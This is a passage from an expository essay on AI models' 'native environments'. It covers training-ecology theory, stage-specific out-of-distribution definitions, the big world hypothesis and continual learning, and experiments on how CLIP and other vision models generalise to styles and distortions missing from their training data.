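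Dalla Riva tested the theory in settings where he could measure every quantity it uses. In small artificial ecologies, the calculated excess matched the theorem exactly, as it must if the mathematics is right. He then built ecologies from real texts and raised the penalty β step by step to see whether the best code dropped distinctions where the threshold predicts. With translations of Dante's *Commedia*, it always did. With the *Communist Manifesto*, it did with one exception. Exceptions are possible because the threshold compares a code only with codes that differ from it by a single split, while the best code overall may differ by more.

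Experiments with trained networks are further from the mathematics because they include the errors of real training. Dalla Riva trained small transformers on English, French and German, then tested them on two unseen languages, Italian and Finnish, and on the Voynich manuscript. Prediction error was lowest on the training languages, higher on the unseen languages and highest on the manuscript, as nearly every theory of learning would predict. Disagreement between separately trained models rose in the same order, which is a more specific result. The theory leads one to expect this, because two models can be equally good on the training ecology and still differ in contexts that training gave no weight. On the no-boundary view, models of equal ability should fail on much the same tasks.

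The bracket experiments vary a weight directly. Code in the language Lisp consists largely of nested brackets, and every opening bracket needs a closing one. Dalla Riva trained small models on Lisp code from a textbook, deleting the brackets from some of it and changing only the share that kept them. He did not label which pieces were correct. He then measured how much better the models predicted correct code than the same code with its brackets shuffled. With no brackets in training the score was −0.002, so the models could not distinguish the two. The score was 0.46 when a tenth of the code kept its brackets and 0.78 when all of it did.

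A tenth of the full exposure therefore produced almost three-fifths of the effect, which suggests that a modest weight is often enough. But brackets are an easy case because they appear in nearly every line of Lisp, so even a tenth of the code contains a great many examples. A rule that applies to one line in a million would be a harder test.

In a related experiment, the post-training data included a special token marking whether the brackets balanced. The models' error in predicting that token fell from 25.6 to 0.19 as the share of labelled data rose. This is weaker evidence that the models learned the structure itself, because they had seen the answer to the test question during training.

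The tiny size of the models and the objective J both limit what these tests can establish. J stands in for a preference for simplicity that networks may or may not have to the same degree, and Dalla Riva does not claim that real training minimises J.

A model can also fail when its code is adequate. Dalla Riva separates the excess, which comes from a missing distinction, from a "decoding gap", which arises when the model has a distinction but fails to use it. Letting a model reason step by step can narrow the decoding gap, but under his assumptions it cannot supply a distinction that the frozen network lacks. So if the bank's model spots renumbered invoices once it can reason step by step, it already had the distinction.

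### Several native environments in one model

The human eye and the human language faculty evolved at different times and under different conditions. Tooby and Cosmides therefore tie each trait's native environment to the period in which selection shaped the trait and then maintained it. A large model's behaviours also arise at different stages of training, and each stage uses different data. If the definition applies to models too, a large model has several native environments.

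Wang and colleagues build the stages into their definition of out-of-distribution. Each stage k, such as pretraining, instruction tuning or later post-training, has its own distribution of data. An input x is out-of-distribution for stage k if it is unlikely in that stage's data, for example if

pₖ(x) < τₖ

where pₖ(x) is the probability of x at that stage and τₖ is a cut-off that the researcher sets. The input counts as out-of-distribution for the model as a whole if this holds for any stage that matters to the task. Their oddly formatted coding request passes the cut-off for pretraining and falls below the one for instruction tuning, so adding more documents about code would be the wrong repair.

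This definition includes one factor of the evolutionary composite, how likely an input is, but omits the other, how much that kind of input shaped the model. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand tasks may change a habit that billions of words of web text did not, and a long stretch of repetitive text may change almost nothing. A rare input can also be harmless if the model treats it like a common one. The cut-offs are arbitrary too. The definition is still useful because it requires anyone who calls an input unfamiliar to name the stage for which it is unfamiliar.

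Bourrat and Griffiths describe a similar case in medicine, where there are two explanations of the rise in type 2 diabetes. One is that people have genes adapted to the scarcity their distant ancestors lived through and now eat a rich diet. The other is that a fetus whose mother is badly nourished develops a metabolism suited to scarcity and then grows up amid plenty. Both are mismatches, but the native environment lasted thousands of generations in the first and less than a year in the second. If the second explanation is right, but not if the first is, the risk should be concentrated in people whose mothers went hungry. Many of the empirical questions are still open, and both mismatches may contribute to the disease.

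A language model's mistake can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the bank's model never replies that it cannot tell whether an invoice is a duplicate. It may have read few documents in which a clerk admits this, or its reinforcement learning may have consisted of tasks that always had an answer. More varied text would help in the first case, and a different scoring rule would help in the second. Later training does not necessarily erase habits from pretraining, and some researchers call those that still show after much further training "embers of autoregression".

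Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, add a source of pressure outside the training of any single model. They ask whether language models can tell us how children acquire language, and they reject many researchers' view that the models are general learners. A finite set of examples never settles what to do with the next case, so every learner needs some bias to go beyond its data. They cite an experiment in which networks of different designs trained on the same ambiguous examples. Transformers inferred a rule based on the hierarchical structure of the sequences, while some other designs inferred one based on linear order.

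The biases of today's models are also a result of selection. Chemla and Nefdt describe a dual optimisation. Training adjusts one network in many tiny steps to reduce its error, while companies and academics compare many networks, develop the best ones and abandon the rest. Chemla and Nefdt roughly estimate that millions of models have been tested so far, based on the number of laboratories and the years they have been at work. The comparisons rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and doing well on these becomes a goal in itself. If models fail on some construction in English grammar, developers try to fix that next, and they keep the models that handle it.

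A benchmark can therefore belong to a model's native environment even if none of its questions was in the training data, because developers used it to choose the model's design, data mixture and training settings. Anyone who treats the benchmark as an independent test of how the model copes with new conditions will expect too much of the model. Chemla and Nefdt set aside reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences guide training, although current models undergo a lot of similar training. Including it would add another source of selection pressure and would not weaken their argument.

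Dalla Riva makes a similar division between a token ecology, which sets the target for next-token prediction, and an evaluation ecology, which determines which models developers keep and build on. The two can give different weights to the same difference. Whether a proof is valid may have little effect on the next word but a large effect on whether customers stay, and the reverse may be true of fine points of spelling. In his simulation of a population of training recipes for the Lisp task, recipes that scored better on brackets left more copies, and the average share of code with brackets rose from 0.47 to 0.89 within 25 generations, though no individual model had this as its goal. He expects models to be weakest on differences that get little weight in both ecologies. He also warns that selection can improve a substitute measure while performance in actual use gets worse.

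Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between learning and evolution. In *The Darwinian Mind of the Machine*, Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026) propose that training is a very fast form of evolution "in environments of pure text". Dalla Riva compares a training run to the development of a single organism and applies the term "evolution" only to competition between whole models. The choice affects which of a model's traits count as inborn, but on either account its native environment is a weighting of situations.

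Different parts of a network may also have their own native environments. Chemla and Nefdt point out that one could join two specialised networks into one, add a mechanism that sends each input to the right half, and get a system that looks general from the outside. Researchers have little evidence on whether large models contain such divisions. If they do, a request that goes to the wrong part could fail even though the skill it needs exists elsewhere in the model.

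### Whether so broad a weighting explains anything

A critic can object that a weighting explains almost nothing if it covers almost every situation. Whenever a model gets something wrong, someone can say afterwards that the situation had too little weight in training, and nobody can show that this explanation is false without a way to check the weight.

Evolutionary psychologists have faced this objection for decades. *The role of 'the environment' in cognitive and evolutionary psychology* argues that saying what a mental mechanism is for seems to require detailed information about its ancestral environment. One difficulty is the disjunction problem. A frog snaps at flies but also at other small dark things that move, and in the ponds where frogs evolved the two were nearly always the same. It is therefore hard to say whether selection shaped the frog to catch flies or to catch small dark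 moving things. Another difficulty is the grain problem, which is how finely to divide the situations that an animal or a model is adapted to. We could describe the bank's model as adapted to text, to business correspondence, or to invoices from firms that never renumber them, and each description would make different failures look like mismatch.

The training-ecology theorem settles part of this for models. Two states count as different if some training context of positive weight gives them different next tokens, and otherwise as the same. The researcher's taste plays no part in this test, but it does affect which states are listed, and a difference missing from the list cannot appear in the result.

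An explanation in terms of weights is empty only if people leave the terms blank until after the failure. Bourrat and Griffiths identify four things that any claim of mismatch has to specify, and for the bank they might be these:

- the unit, meaning whatever is supposed to be mismatched (the model's way of spotting duplicates)
- the actual environment (this bank's queue of invoices)
- the reference environment (a mixture like that of training, in which duplicates nearly always share a number)
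- the measure of success (the share of duplicates caught)

There is a mismatch if the unit would score higher in the reference environment than in the actual one. The bank can specify the unit, the score and both environments before it runs a test, and the claim of mismatch is wrong if the model catches no more duplicates in the reference mixture than in the actual one. Bourrat and Griffiths accept that the idea can be used only as rigorously as researchers can determine the native environment. It works best when a condition stayed constant for most of a species' history and then underwent a documented change, as when people in rich countries lost nearly all of their intestinal worms.

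The transformer of Jagadish and colleagues did worse on falling lines than on rising ones, which anyone could have predicted from the training data alone. Typing errors lowered Llama's exam score. A supporter of the weighting view could suggest that this happened because typos are common on the web but seldom appear in exam questions where one letter matters. That may be true, but nobody had counted such cases beforehand, so for now it is a guess made to fit the result.

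For large models, Dalla Riva proposes holding the type of question fixed and varying only how much a distinction helped prediction in training. Errors should be highest where the distinction helped least. Models with similar training should agree on distinctions that helped a lot and disagree on those that helped little. Developers with access to their training data could test both predictions now. Outsiders often cannot, which is why Wang and colleagues classify training data as fully, partly or not at all observable. NVIDIA's published data mixture would be a reasonable place to start. However, counting documents shows only how often something occurred, and estimating how strongly it affected the network would take further experiments.

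Outsiders can examine the benchmarks, since most of the well-known ones are public. A researcher could write new tasks that need the same reasoning as a popular benchmark, present them in a form that no benchmark uses, and check that people find them as hard as the benchmark's own. If selection has fitted models to the benchmarks, successive generations should improve more on the benchmark than on the new tasks.

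## The view that the world always exceeds what an agent has learned

A weighting describes the situations that training contained, but the world contains more situations than any training can. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed developed this idea into what they call the big world hypothesis. According to the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's summary of a talk by Javed (Amii, 2023), for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best way to act "even in the limit of infinite data". In their 2024 paper on the hypothesis, Javed and Sutton hold that such an agent can represent neither all the states of the world nor the best action in each.

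A bank with 300 accounts, each either open or frozen, can be in 2³⁰⁰ states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No computer could store a separate decision for each state, and more data would not help because the limit is storage. An agent therefore has to rely on an approximation that treats many states alike.

Javed and Sutton argue that a bigger computer does not solve the problem, because more computing power also makes the world more complex. In the 2026 Sequoia Capital interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls the hypothesis obvious because the world contains many other agents. If the bank buys a stronger model to detect fraud, for example, the fraudsters can buy one too. The argument is most convincing where opponents or competitors adapt, and less so for tasks like adding up a column of figures,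 which better computers have not made harder.

### Small worlds and large worlds

In Savage's theory of rational choice, published in 1954, a person lists every state the world might be in and what each possible act would lead to in each state. He thought the theory suited only small worlds, where someone can write such a list. A lottery is a small world, but running a bank's payments for ten years belongs to a large world, because some of what will matter has not yet occurred to anyone.

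Savage's large worlds are not quite the same as Javed and Sutton's big ones. Chess is a small world for Savage because its rules determine every possible position, but it is big for Javed and Sutton because it has far too many positions for any computer to store. The bank's world is large in Savage's sense even for a computer with unlimited memory, because a supplier will invent a new numbering scheme next year that nobody can list today.

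Sutton objects to synthetic data, which developers generate to supplement the finite stock of human writing, because a short program that generates data produces "a small world", much simpler than the real one. His interviewer replied that developers can generate endlessly many worlds, and that some makers of self-driving cars have trained mainly in simulation with good results. Javed answered that engineers must have kept correcting those simulators whenever they found a gap between simulation and reality. If so, people supplied the knowledge of what was missing. Javed thus concedes that simulation can work well once someone has checked it against the world. He and Sutton have a commercial interest in the argument, because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience.

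Sutton argues that agents need continual learning because they can only approximate the world, and so need an approximation "tuned to the part of the world we're in". On this account, an agent always has a native environment, the part of the world its approximation currently fits, and can acquire a new one by learning. If developers freeze a model's parameters at release, its native environment remains the one it had at the end of training.

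### Why a small agent might need to keep learning

Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, turned the idea into requirements for test environments. They limit how much an agent can remember. If Hₜ is everything the agent has observed up to time t, and Uₜ is what it has retained, then its capacity c sets the limit

I(Hₜ; Uₜ) ≤ c

where I is again the information that one quantity carries about another. The agent's error is the average gap between the predictions it makes from Uₜ and the best predictions anyone could make from Hₜ. In the environments they want, the error of the best agent of capacity c falls in proportion to

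1 / cᵏ

for some positive number k. If k is 1, ten times the capacity cuts the error to a tenth, and the next tenfold increase does the same again. If k is ½, it takes a hundredfold increase to achieve this. They modelled the rule on language models, whose error researchers have found to follow a similar curve as computing power grows. In classical statistical problems, by contrast, the error shrinks exponentially, so extra capacity soon has almost nothing left to improve.

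They also require that even the best agent never stops learning, which can be true even in a world that never changes. Suppose a thousand suppliers have fixed habits: half give a resent invoice a new number and half keep the old one. A clerk's notebook has room for ten suppliers, and after each invoice the clerk learns that supplier's habit. Each supplier sends its invoices in runs of 20. A clerk who keeps replacing old notes has to guess only at the start of each run and gets about 2.5% of invoices wrong. A clerk who filled the notebook last year and never changes it has to guess for 99% of suppliers and gets 49.5% of invoices wrong.

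Kumar and colleagues split an agent's error into two parts. Forgetting is losing retained information that would have helped predict what comes next, and implasticity is failing to take in new information that would have helped. On this definition, losing information adds no error if it would not have helped predict the future. The clerk with the old notebook has forgotten nothing, so all of the clerk's errors come from implasticity.

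But if the same invoices arrive in random order, fresh notes are worth no more than old ones, and both clerks err about half the time. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could keep meeting new information but gain nothing by replacing old information with it. They set such environments aside as unrealistic without offering evidence. How much a frozen model loses therefore depends on the order in which its work arrives, and the size of the world does not determine that order.

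### An agent inside its own world

The capacity limit in that model is an assumption. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) derive a limit from the fact that an agent is part of its environment.

They assume that the environment can carry out any computation that a computer can, and that it consists of cells that all follow the same rule. Each cell's next value depends only on a finite set of cells around it. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white squares in which each square's next colour depends on its own colour and its eight neighbours'. An agent in such a world is an automaton, a finite pattern of cells that follow the same rule as the rest of the world. Some of its cells receive input, others produce output, and the rest hold its internal state.

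Suppose also that, over some fixed number of steps, nothing outside the agent affects its internal cells except through its input cells. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the agent then faces a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. In this model, the agent sees only part of the world's state, and the next state depends on the present state and the agent's action. Unusually, the states here are countably infinite, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on without end.

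The agent, however, has a finite number of internal states. Suppose a device with four internal states and no input has to flash a light at regular intervals. After at most four steps it must return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself, so the longest interval it can keep between flashes is four steps. With eight states, the longest interval is eight steps.

Lewandowski and colleagues call an embedded agent constrained whatever its capacity, because for every size of agent there is some behaviour that an agent of that size cannot produce. In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers can in principle enlarge the agent until it exceeds its environment, but this is impossible for an embedded agent. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that an exact model of the world would have to include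 an exact model of the agent, which alone would be as big as the whole agent.

The proof shows that some behaviours are impossible for the device, but not that anyone needs them, and perhaps nobody wants a light that flashes on every ninth step. The limit on counting applies to a device that relies only on its internal states. If the device could make marks on paper and read them back, it could count much further. Alan Turing's model of a general-purpose computer is a finite device of this kind, with an endless tape to write on.

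Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a measure of how well an agent keeps adapting, which they call interactivity. It uses algorithmic complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. Interactivity over the agent's next T steps is

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

If describing an agent's next actions takes 1,000 bits from scratch but only 300 bits given its past, its interactivity is 700 bits. An agent that always does the same thing scores about zero because its future is simple to begin with, and so does one that tosses a coin for every action, because its past does not help predict its future. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach rises with its capacity, and that an agent trying to maximise a measurable version of interactivity does worse if it stops learning.

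The second proof depends heavily on how Lewandowski and colleagues measure interactivity. Nobody can compute K in general, so they compare two predictors of the agent's behaviour, one that keeps learning and a copy frozen at the start, and subtract the learning predictor's error from the frozen copy's. If learning stops, the two predictors are identical and the score is zero by definition. A fixed rule that pays every invoice correctly would therefore score zero. They call the claim that interactivity measures a capacity for continual adaptation speculative and philosophical.

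In their experiment, the agent observed only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. Deep networks with linear units sustained their interactivity, and deeper ones reached much higher levels. Networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear kind, soon collapsed. This is useful evidence about learning algorithms, but it cannot show how often a frozen model fails in an outside world, because the agent had none.

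### What no adjustment of the parameters can supply

The big world hypothesis concerns an agent that is too small for its world. Wang and colleagues define the set of inputs that a model can reach, and they call the limit of this set the parameter coverage ceiling. This limit would confine an agent of any size.

One kind of input beyond the ceiling requires information that was in no training data. Adjusting a model can add only what the adjustment data contain. Suppose a supplier and the bank have signed a private contract that allows two payments for one order. If the bank adjusted its model on thousands of incoming invoices, the model would learn what these invoices look like, but not the terms of the contract. A network with unlimited capacity would not learn the terms either, so this limit differs from the one the big world hypothesis describes, which remains however much data an agent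 has.

The argument is weaker for the other kind, which needs exact computation, such as multiplying very long numbers. Wang and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which transformers failed at such tasks beyond a modest length, and theoretical results on what a network of limited depth can compute. But a larger or better-trained network may handle longer numbers, so this ceiling can move. A model can also go beyond what a single pass through the network can do by writing down its intermediate steps and reading them back, like the device with marks on paper. Wang and colleagues claim a proof of the ceiling in their abstract, but the main text gives only an "argument sketch", and they say that a rigorous version would have to define more precisely which adjustments are feasible.

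They call a deployment open-ended if nobody can list or bound the possible shifts when designing the system. This is very close to Savage's large world, and they respond by letting the system use resources outside the model. It can search documents that someone updates every day, use a calculator or pass the case to a person. The system can then handle every input the model could handle alone, plus any that some sequence of outside resources makes solvable. In the contract example, a search of the bank's files would be enough.

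A system has to detect that it needs information before it can look it up. Wang and colleagues' agentic system begins with this diagnosis, but the ability to diagnose is usually learned, so it can also be fitted to the wrong conditions. If an invoice looks ordinary, for example, nothing in it prompts the bank's model to search for a contract. Wang and colleagues list better diagnosis as an open problem, and expect it to be harder when developers can see only part of the training data.

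The outside resource must also contain the answer. If the supplier agreed the terms by phone and nobody wrote them down, a search won't find them. Asking a person works only if the right person is available and remembers.

Outside resources also introduce errors. A system that takes ten steps, each correct 98% of the time, gets all ten right only about 82% of the time if the errors are independent and nothing catches them. Wang and colleagues concede that a system may be less reliable than its parts. They reply that people can inspect a retrieved document or a calculator's output, which makes such failures easier to notice than a model's fluent mistake. This helps if the bank has staff to inspect them.

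Javed would still find this insufficient. He accepts that a model can use new information in its prompt, but thinks its parameters need to change as well. He gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and cannot walk, but relearn over two or three years by watching their feet. This human analogy shows little about language models. Dalla Riva's result on what a prompt cannot restore is more relevant.

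### What permanent incompleteness implies

None of these limits implies that failures will be frequent. The bank's 300 accounts have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, but a payment involves only two accounts. A rule that checks whether each of them is frozen has only four cases to handle, and it gets this check right in every combination. Take-the-best also succeeds while ignoring most of the available information. Under the rule of Kumar and colleagues, error falls as 1/c, so it never reaches zero, but it drops below any given level if capacity keeps growing and the world does not grow with it.

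In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern criticises a similar inference by some sceptics, who argue that AI must remain weak because many computing problems become intractable as they grow. Gwern replies that this argument rests on many questionable premises and overlooks, among other things, that a small advantage in intelligence can have disproportionate effects. Formal limits on all agents do not determine how well a particular agent performs in practice.

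The harm a model's failures cause depends on more than how often they happen. Most of what a model doesn't know about the world has no effect on its work, but rare failures can be expensive. A bank that makes 200,000 payments a day and gets one in 100,000 wrong will send two wrong payments a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on the sums and on whether the bank can get the money back, and neither can be inferred from the size of the world.

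These limits also don't show that the agent has a native environment. The proof by Lewandowski and colleagues covers every finite automaton, including one with randomly drawn rules, which has limits even though nothing has fitted it to any environment. An agent can also meet its limits on familiar material. Sums are common in training text, yet exact arithmetic is one of Wang and colleagues' main examples of an input beyond the ceiling.

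A limited agent has a native environment only if, as Sutton further claims, its approximation fits some parts of the world better than others. The weighting view provides a mechanism, since the training weights determine what a model of limited capacity leaves out. How uneven the fit is in large models is an empirical question, and researchers' expectations differ widely. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, places the big world hypothesis at one end of the range and the platonic representation hypothesis, that deep networks will continue to converge on a shared statistical model of reality, at the other. If the platonic representation hypothesis is right, the part of the world a model fits best should matter less as models improve, though models could still share omissions because they learn from much the same records. Jeen expects a gap between agents' training environments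 and the world they work in to be inevitable where people cannot simulate that world without a lot of resources.

The big world view and the no-boundary view both explain failures by missing capacity or missing information, without drawing a line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Someone who says only that the boundary has disappeared for practical purposes can accept every theorem above. The two views differ on whether the gaps can be closed in advance. If the no-boundary view is right, the bank's list of failures should get shorter and shorter as it makes repairs. On the big world view, the list never ends, because the bank keeps meeting cases that the model lacks the capacity for or that nobody foresaw. The bank therefore has to keep checking the model's work, and preferably keep training it, for as long as the model is in use.

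The bank could test this with three versions of one model. The first stays frozen as released. The second is also frozen but can search a record of past invoices and corrections. The third learns from the same record by updating its parameters every night. If the searching version keeps up with the learning version for a year, that supports the no-boundary view, because the model lacked only stored information and a way to look it up. If the learning version pulls ahead and its lead grows, Sutton and Javed are right, at least about this bank. A lead that appears in the first weeks and then stays constant would fit the weighting view better.

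## Image models: does web-scale data teach general vision or cover more styles?

Training on varied images might teach a model general rules, so that one trained on photographs, cartoons and oil paintings would also recognise a bicycle in embroidery, which it had never seen. Or it might only add to the styles the model can handle, so that training on cartoons helps with cartoons but not with embroidery. Gaps in the training data matter little if variety teaches general rules, but if it only adds styles, a broadly trained model still has a native environment, though a very large one.

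Image models allow a cleaner test of this than language models do, because a program can tell drawings from photographs fairly reliably. Researchers can remove a whole style from the training data, train a new model on the rest, and test it on the missing style.

### CLIP and the sketches

Before web-scale training, vision researchers mostly used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled images, nearly all photographs. Models trained on it did badly on the same kinds of object in other styles. A model that correctly classifies 68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs typically scores about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, a test of roughly 50,000 black-and-white sketches.

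In 2021 OpenAI presented CLIP, which it had trained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same with a caption. Training makes the lists similar for matching images and captions and dissimilar for the rest. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a bicycle", and picks the one whose list is most similar to the picture's. A version of CLIP that classified 63% of the ordinary photographs correctly also managed 42% of the sketches, at least three times what one would expect of a model trained on ImageNet. Many researchers concluded that CLIP generalised to new styles.

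Lin and colleagues work out the score that a perfectly trained model of this type would give to an image x and a caption c:

score(x, c) = τ log [p(c | x) / p(c)] + b(x)

Here p(c) is how often the caption occurs overall, p(c | x) is how often it goes with this image, and τ is a positive constant. The term b(x) depends only on the image, so it doesn't affect which caption scores highest. If one caption in 1,000 mentions a bicycle but nine in ten captions of pictures like this one do, the ratio p(c | x)/p(c) is 900 and the bicycle caption scores highly. But the training data determine this ratio only for the kinds of picture they contain. If they contain no drawings, the score for a drawn bicycle depends on how the network extends what it learned from photographs.

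### Removing near-copies of the test images

LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, contains many sketches. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP did well on sketches because it had trained on nearly identical ones. They found near-duplicates in LAION-400M for 3.1% of the test sketches, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training images. CLIP got up to 69% of the sketches right when the training data contained a copy, and 35% when it contained nothing similar.

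To make the web data no more similar to the test than ImageNet is, they then found the ImageNet training image most similar to each test sketch and deleted every web image that was even more similar to that sketch. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. A CLIP model trained from scratch on the rest got 44.8% of the sketches right, compared with 50.2% before the deletions and the 14% typical of a model trained on ImageNet alone.

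The small drop is only limited evidence for general vision, because the procedure did not remove whole styles. For a test sketch of a dog, it deleted similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed this out, and said they had not tried to remove sketching as a style because they saw no fair way to define it (for example, whether a tattoo counts). They left open whether CLIP could work out what a sketched dog looks like from sketched cats and photographed dogs.

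### Removing a whole style

A year later, in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), members of the same group, defined an image as natural if it preserves fine texture, as photographs do, and as a rendition if its textures are flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and graphics. One of them labelled 19,000 web images by hand, and they used these labels to train and check programs that sorted about 200 million images. They kept only the images that the programs classified with high confidence, which left 57 million natural images (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition). They also found that the training data of the 2023 experiment still contained at least 11 million renditions.

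They trained CLIP from scratch on LAION-Natural and, for comparison, on a random web sample of the same size, in which an estimated 8% to 14% of the images were renditions. In two more training sets, they replaced some of the natural images with renditions. They also cleaned the tests, because about a tenth of the images in ImageNet-R, a widely used rendition test, were natural. The accuracies below are averages over the cleaned tests.

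| Training set (57 million images) | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 13 million natural images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million natural images replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

The model trained only on natural images did as well as the others on natural images but lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions. On most rendition tests, its accuracy was about 0.4 times that of the comparison model. Increasing the training set from 4 million to 57 million images hardly changed this ratio.

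Still, 17.8% is far better than guessing, which would give at most 0.5% because each test has at least 200 categories. Photographs alone therefore teach a model something about drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also added renditions step by step to fixed sets of photographs. The more photographs a model had trained on, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. A small number of renditions helped more than a much larger number of additional photographs. A model that has learned one style seems to need fewer examples of the next, but it still needs some.

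Two weaknesses of the experiment could bias the measured gap in opposite directions. The sorting was imperfect, so LAION-Natural may still contain some renditions, which would have helped the model trained on it and made the gap look smaller than it is. The experiment also did not match the objects in the two training sets. If some objects appear on the web mainly in drawings, the natural-only model would have seen them less often and done worse for a reason other than style.

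*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization? (2025)* reports an experiment that addresses the second weakness. The researchers varied the styles and kinds of object CLIP trained on, while keeping the number of images and the type of model constant. They tested every version on the same combinations of object and style, none of which had appeared in training. CLIP did better on these after training on many styles than after training on few styles or only on natural images. Variety therefore does help with a style that is missing from training, which we would not expect if its only benefit were covering more styles.

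Another study from that year, *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild (2025)*, reports that further training on ImageNet lowered CLIP's accuracy on datasets that differ more from ImageNet. CLIP's original data probably covered most of those styles, so the drop fits the idea that later training can shift a model's native environment. The researchers also made CLIP forget some styles through unlearning, which adjusts a network until it loses particular knowledge. They conclude that adapting CLIP to styles it has never seen requires different training methods. However, forgetting a style only approximates never having seen it, because unlearning can leave traces of the style or damage other abilities.

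### Distortions that researchers had to invent

A style can be missing because researchers removed it or because it did not exist. Li and colleagues took the second route with LAION-C. The standard test of robustness had been ImageNet-C, which adds disturbances such as blur, noise and digital artefacts to ImageNet photographs. When they searched LAION-400M for these disturbances, they easily found similar images, since people post blurred and badly compressed pictures all the time. They therefore designed six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web:

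- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another small picture of a similar colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and displaces its colours.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture in short, bent strokes.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with circles, stars and squares.
- Stickers covers it with patches from other pictures.

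To check that LAION-C was further from the training data than ImageNet-C, they measured the distance between sets of images by comparing the average and spread of the features that a neural network extracts from them. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. The network was trained by CLIP's method, so the distances depend on how a CLIP model represents images. They also took LAION-C's greater difficulty as evidence that it is less familiar, but that can't help decide whether unfamiliarity causes difficulty.

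They tested 58 vision models on 16 broad categories such as dog, boat and chair, applying each distortion at five strengths. Nineteen people in a darkened room also classified distorted pictures, 11,400 in total, seeing each for 2.5 seconds. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the five strengths, for the best person, the best of the 18 models that Li and colleagues report in detail, and one large model pretrained on two billion web images. For the large model, it gives results before and after extra training on the same distortions. Guessing would give about 6%.

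| Distortion | Best person | Best model | Large web model | Same model after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0 | 53.6 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 55.3 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 78.7 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 63.4 | 98.6 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 40.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 35.7 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 67.4 |

The best single model, EVA-G, averaged 67.5% over the six distortions, against 55.2% for the best people and 47.0% for the average person. A ResNet-50, an older network trained only on ImageNet, averaged 19.9%. A few years earlier, people had been far better than models at such tasks. These results are the best evidence in this section for general vision, because the models' training data almost certainly didn't include these distortions.

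But the models may not have seen past the distortions as people do. The stickers hid between 66% and 92% of the object, and some models apparently guessed it from bits of background that were still visible. Li and colleagues also compared which pictures people and models got wrong, using

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of pictures that both got right or both got wrong, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If a person gets 50% right and a model 60%, they should agree on half the pictures by chance. If they agree on 65%, κ is 0.3. The measured values stayed below about 0.45, so models and people often failed on different pictures.

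Some of the distortions may also have been less new than they looked. EVA-G's developers hid patches of its training images and trained it to fill them in, a method called masked image modelling. Li and colleagues suggest that this may explain why models do so well when something covers the object. If so, the training task resembled the test, even though the training images contained nothing like it.

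Before the extra training, the large web model classified 99.8% of the undistorted pictures correctly but averaged about 57% on the distorted ones. After training on some 336,000 distorted pictures, the same network averaged about 88%. The distorted pictures therefore still held enough information to classify most of them, and the network was big enough to use it. Part of the improvement probably came from learning quirks of the distortions that a person would never use.

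Two other models in the study had almost the same average score, 47.7% and 47.1%, but very different weaknesses. BEiT-v2-L, trained with masked image modelling, got 43.8% with stickers and only 11.8% with geometric shapes. A vision transformer trained differently got 17.6% with stickers and 42.4% with shapes. The no-boundary view predicts that equally able models will fail on much the same tasks. These two did not, but neither was trained on web-scale data. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, both general-purpose models, averaged 54.1% and 50.2%, and the largest gap between them was 19 points, on glitched pictures.

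### Later vision-language models

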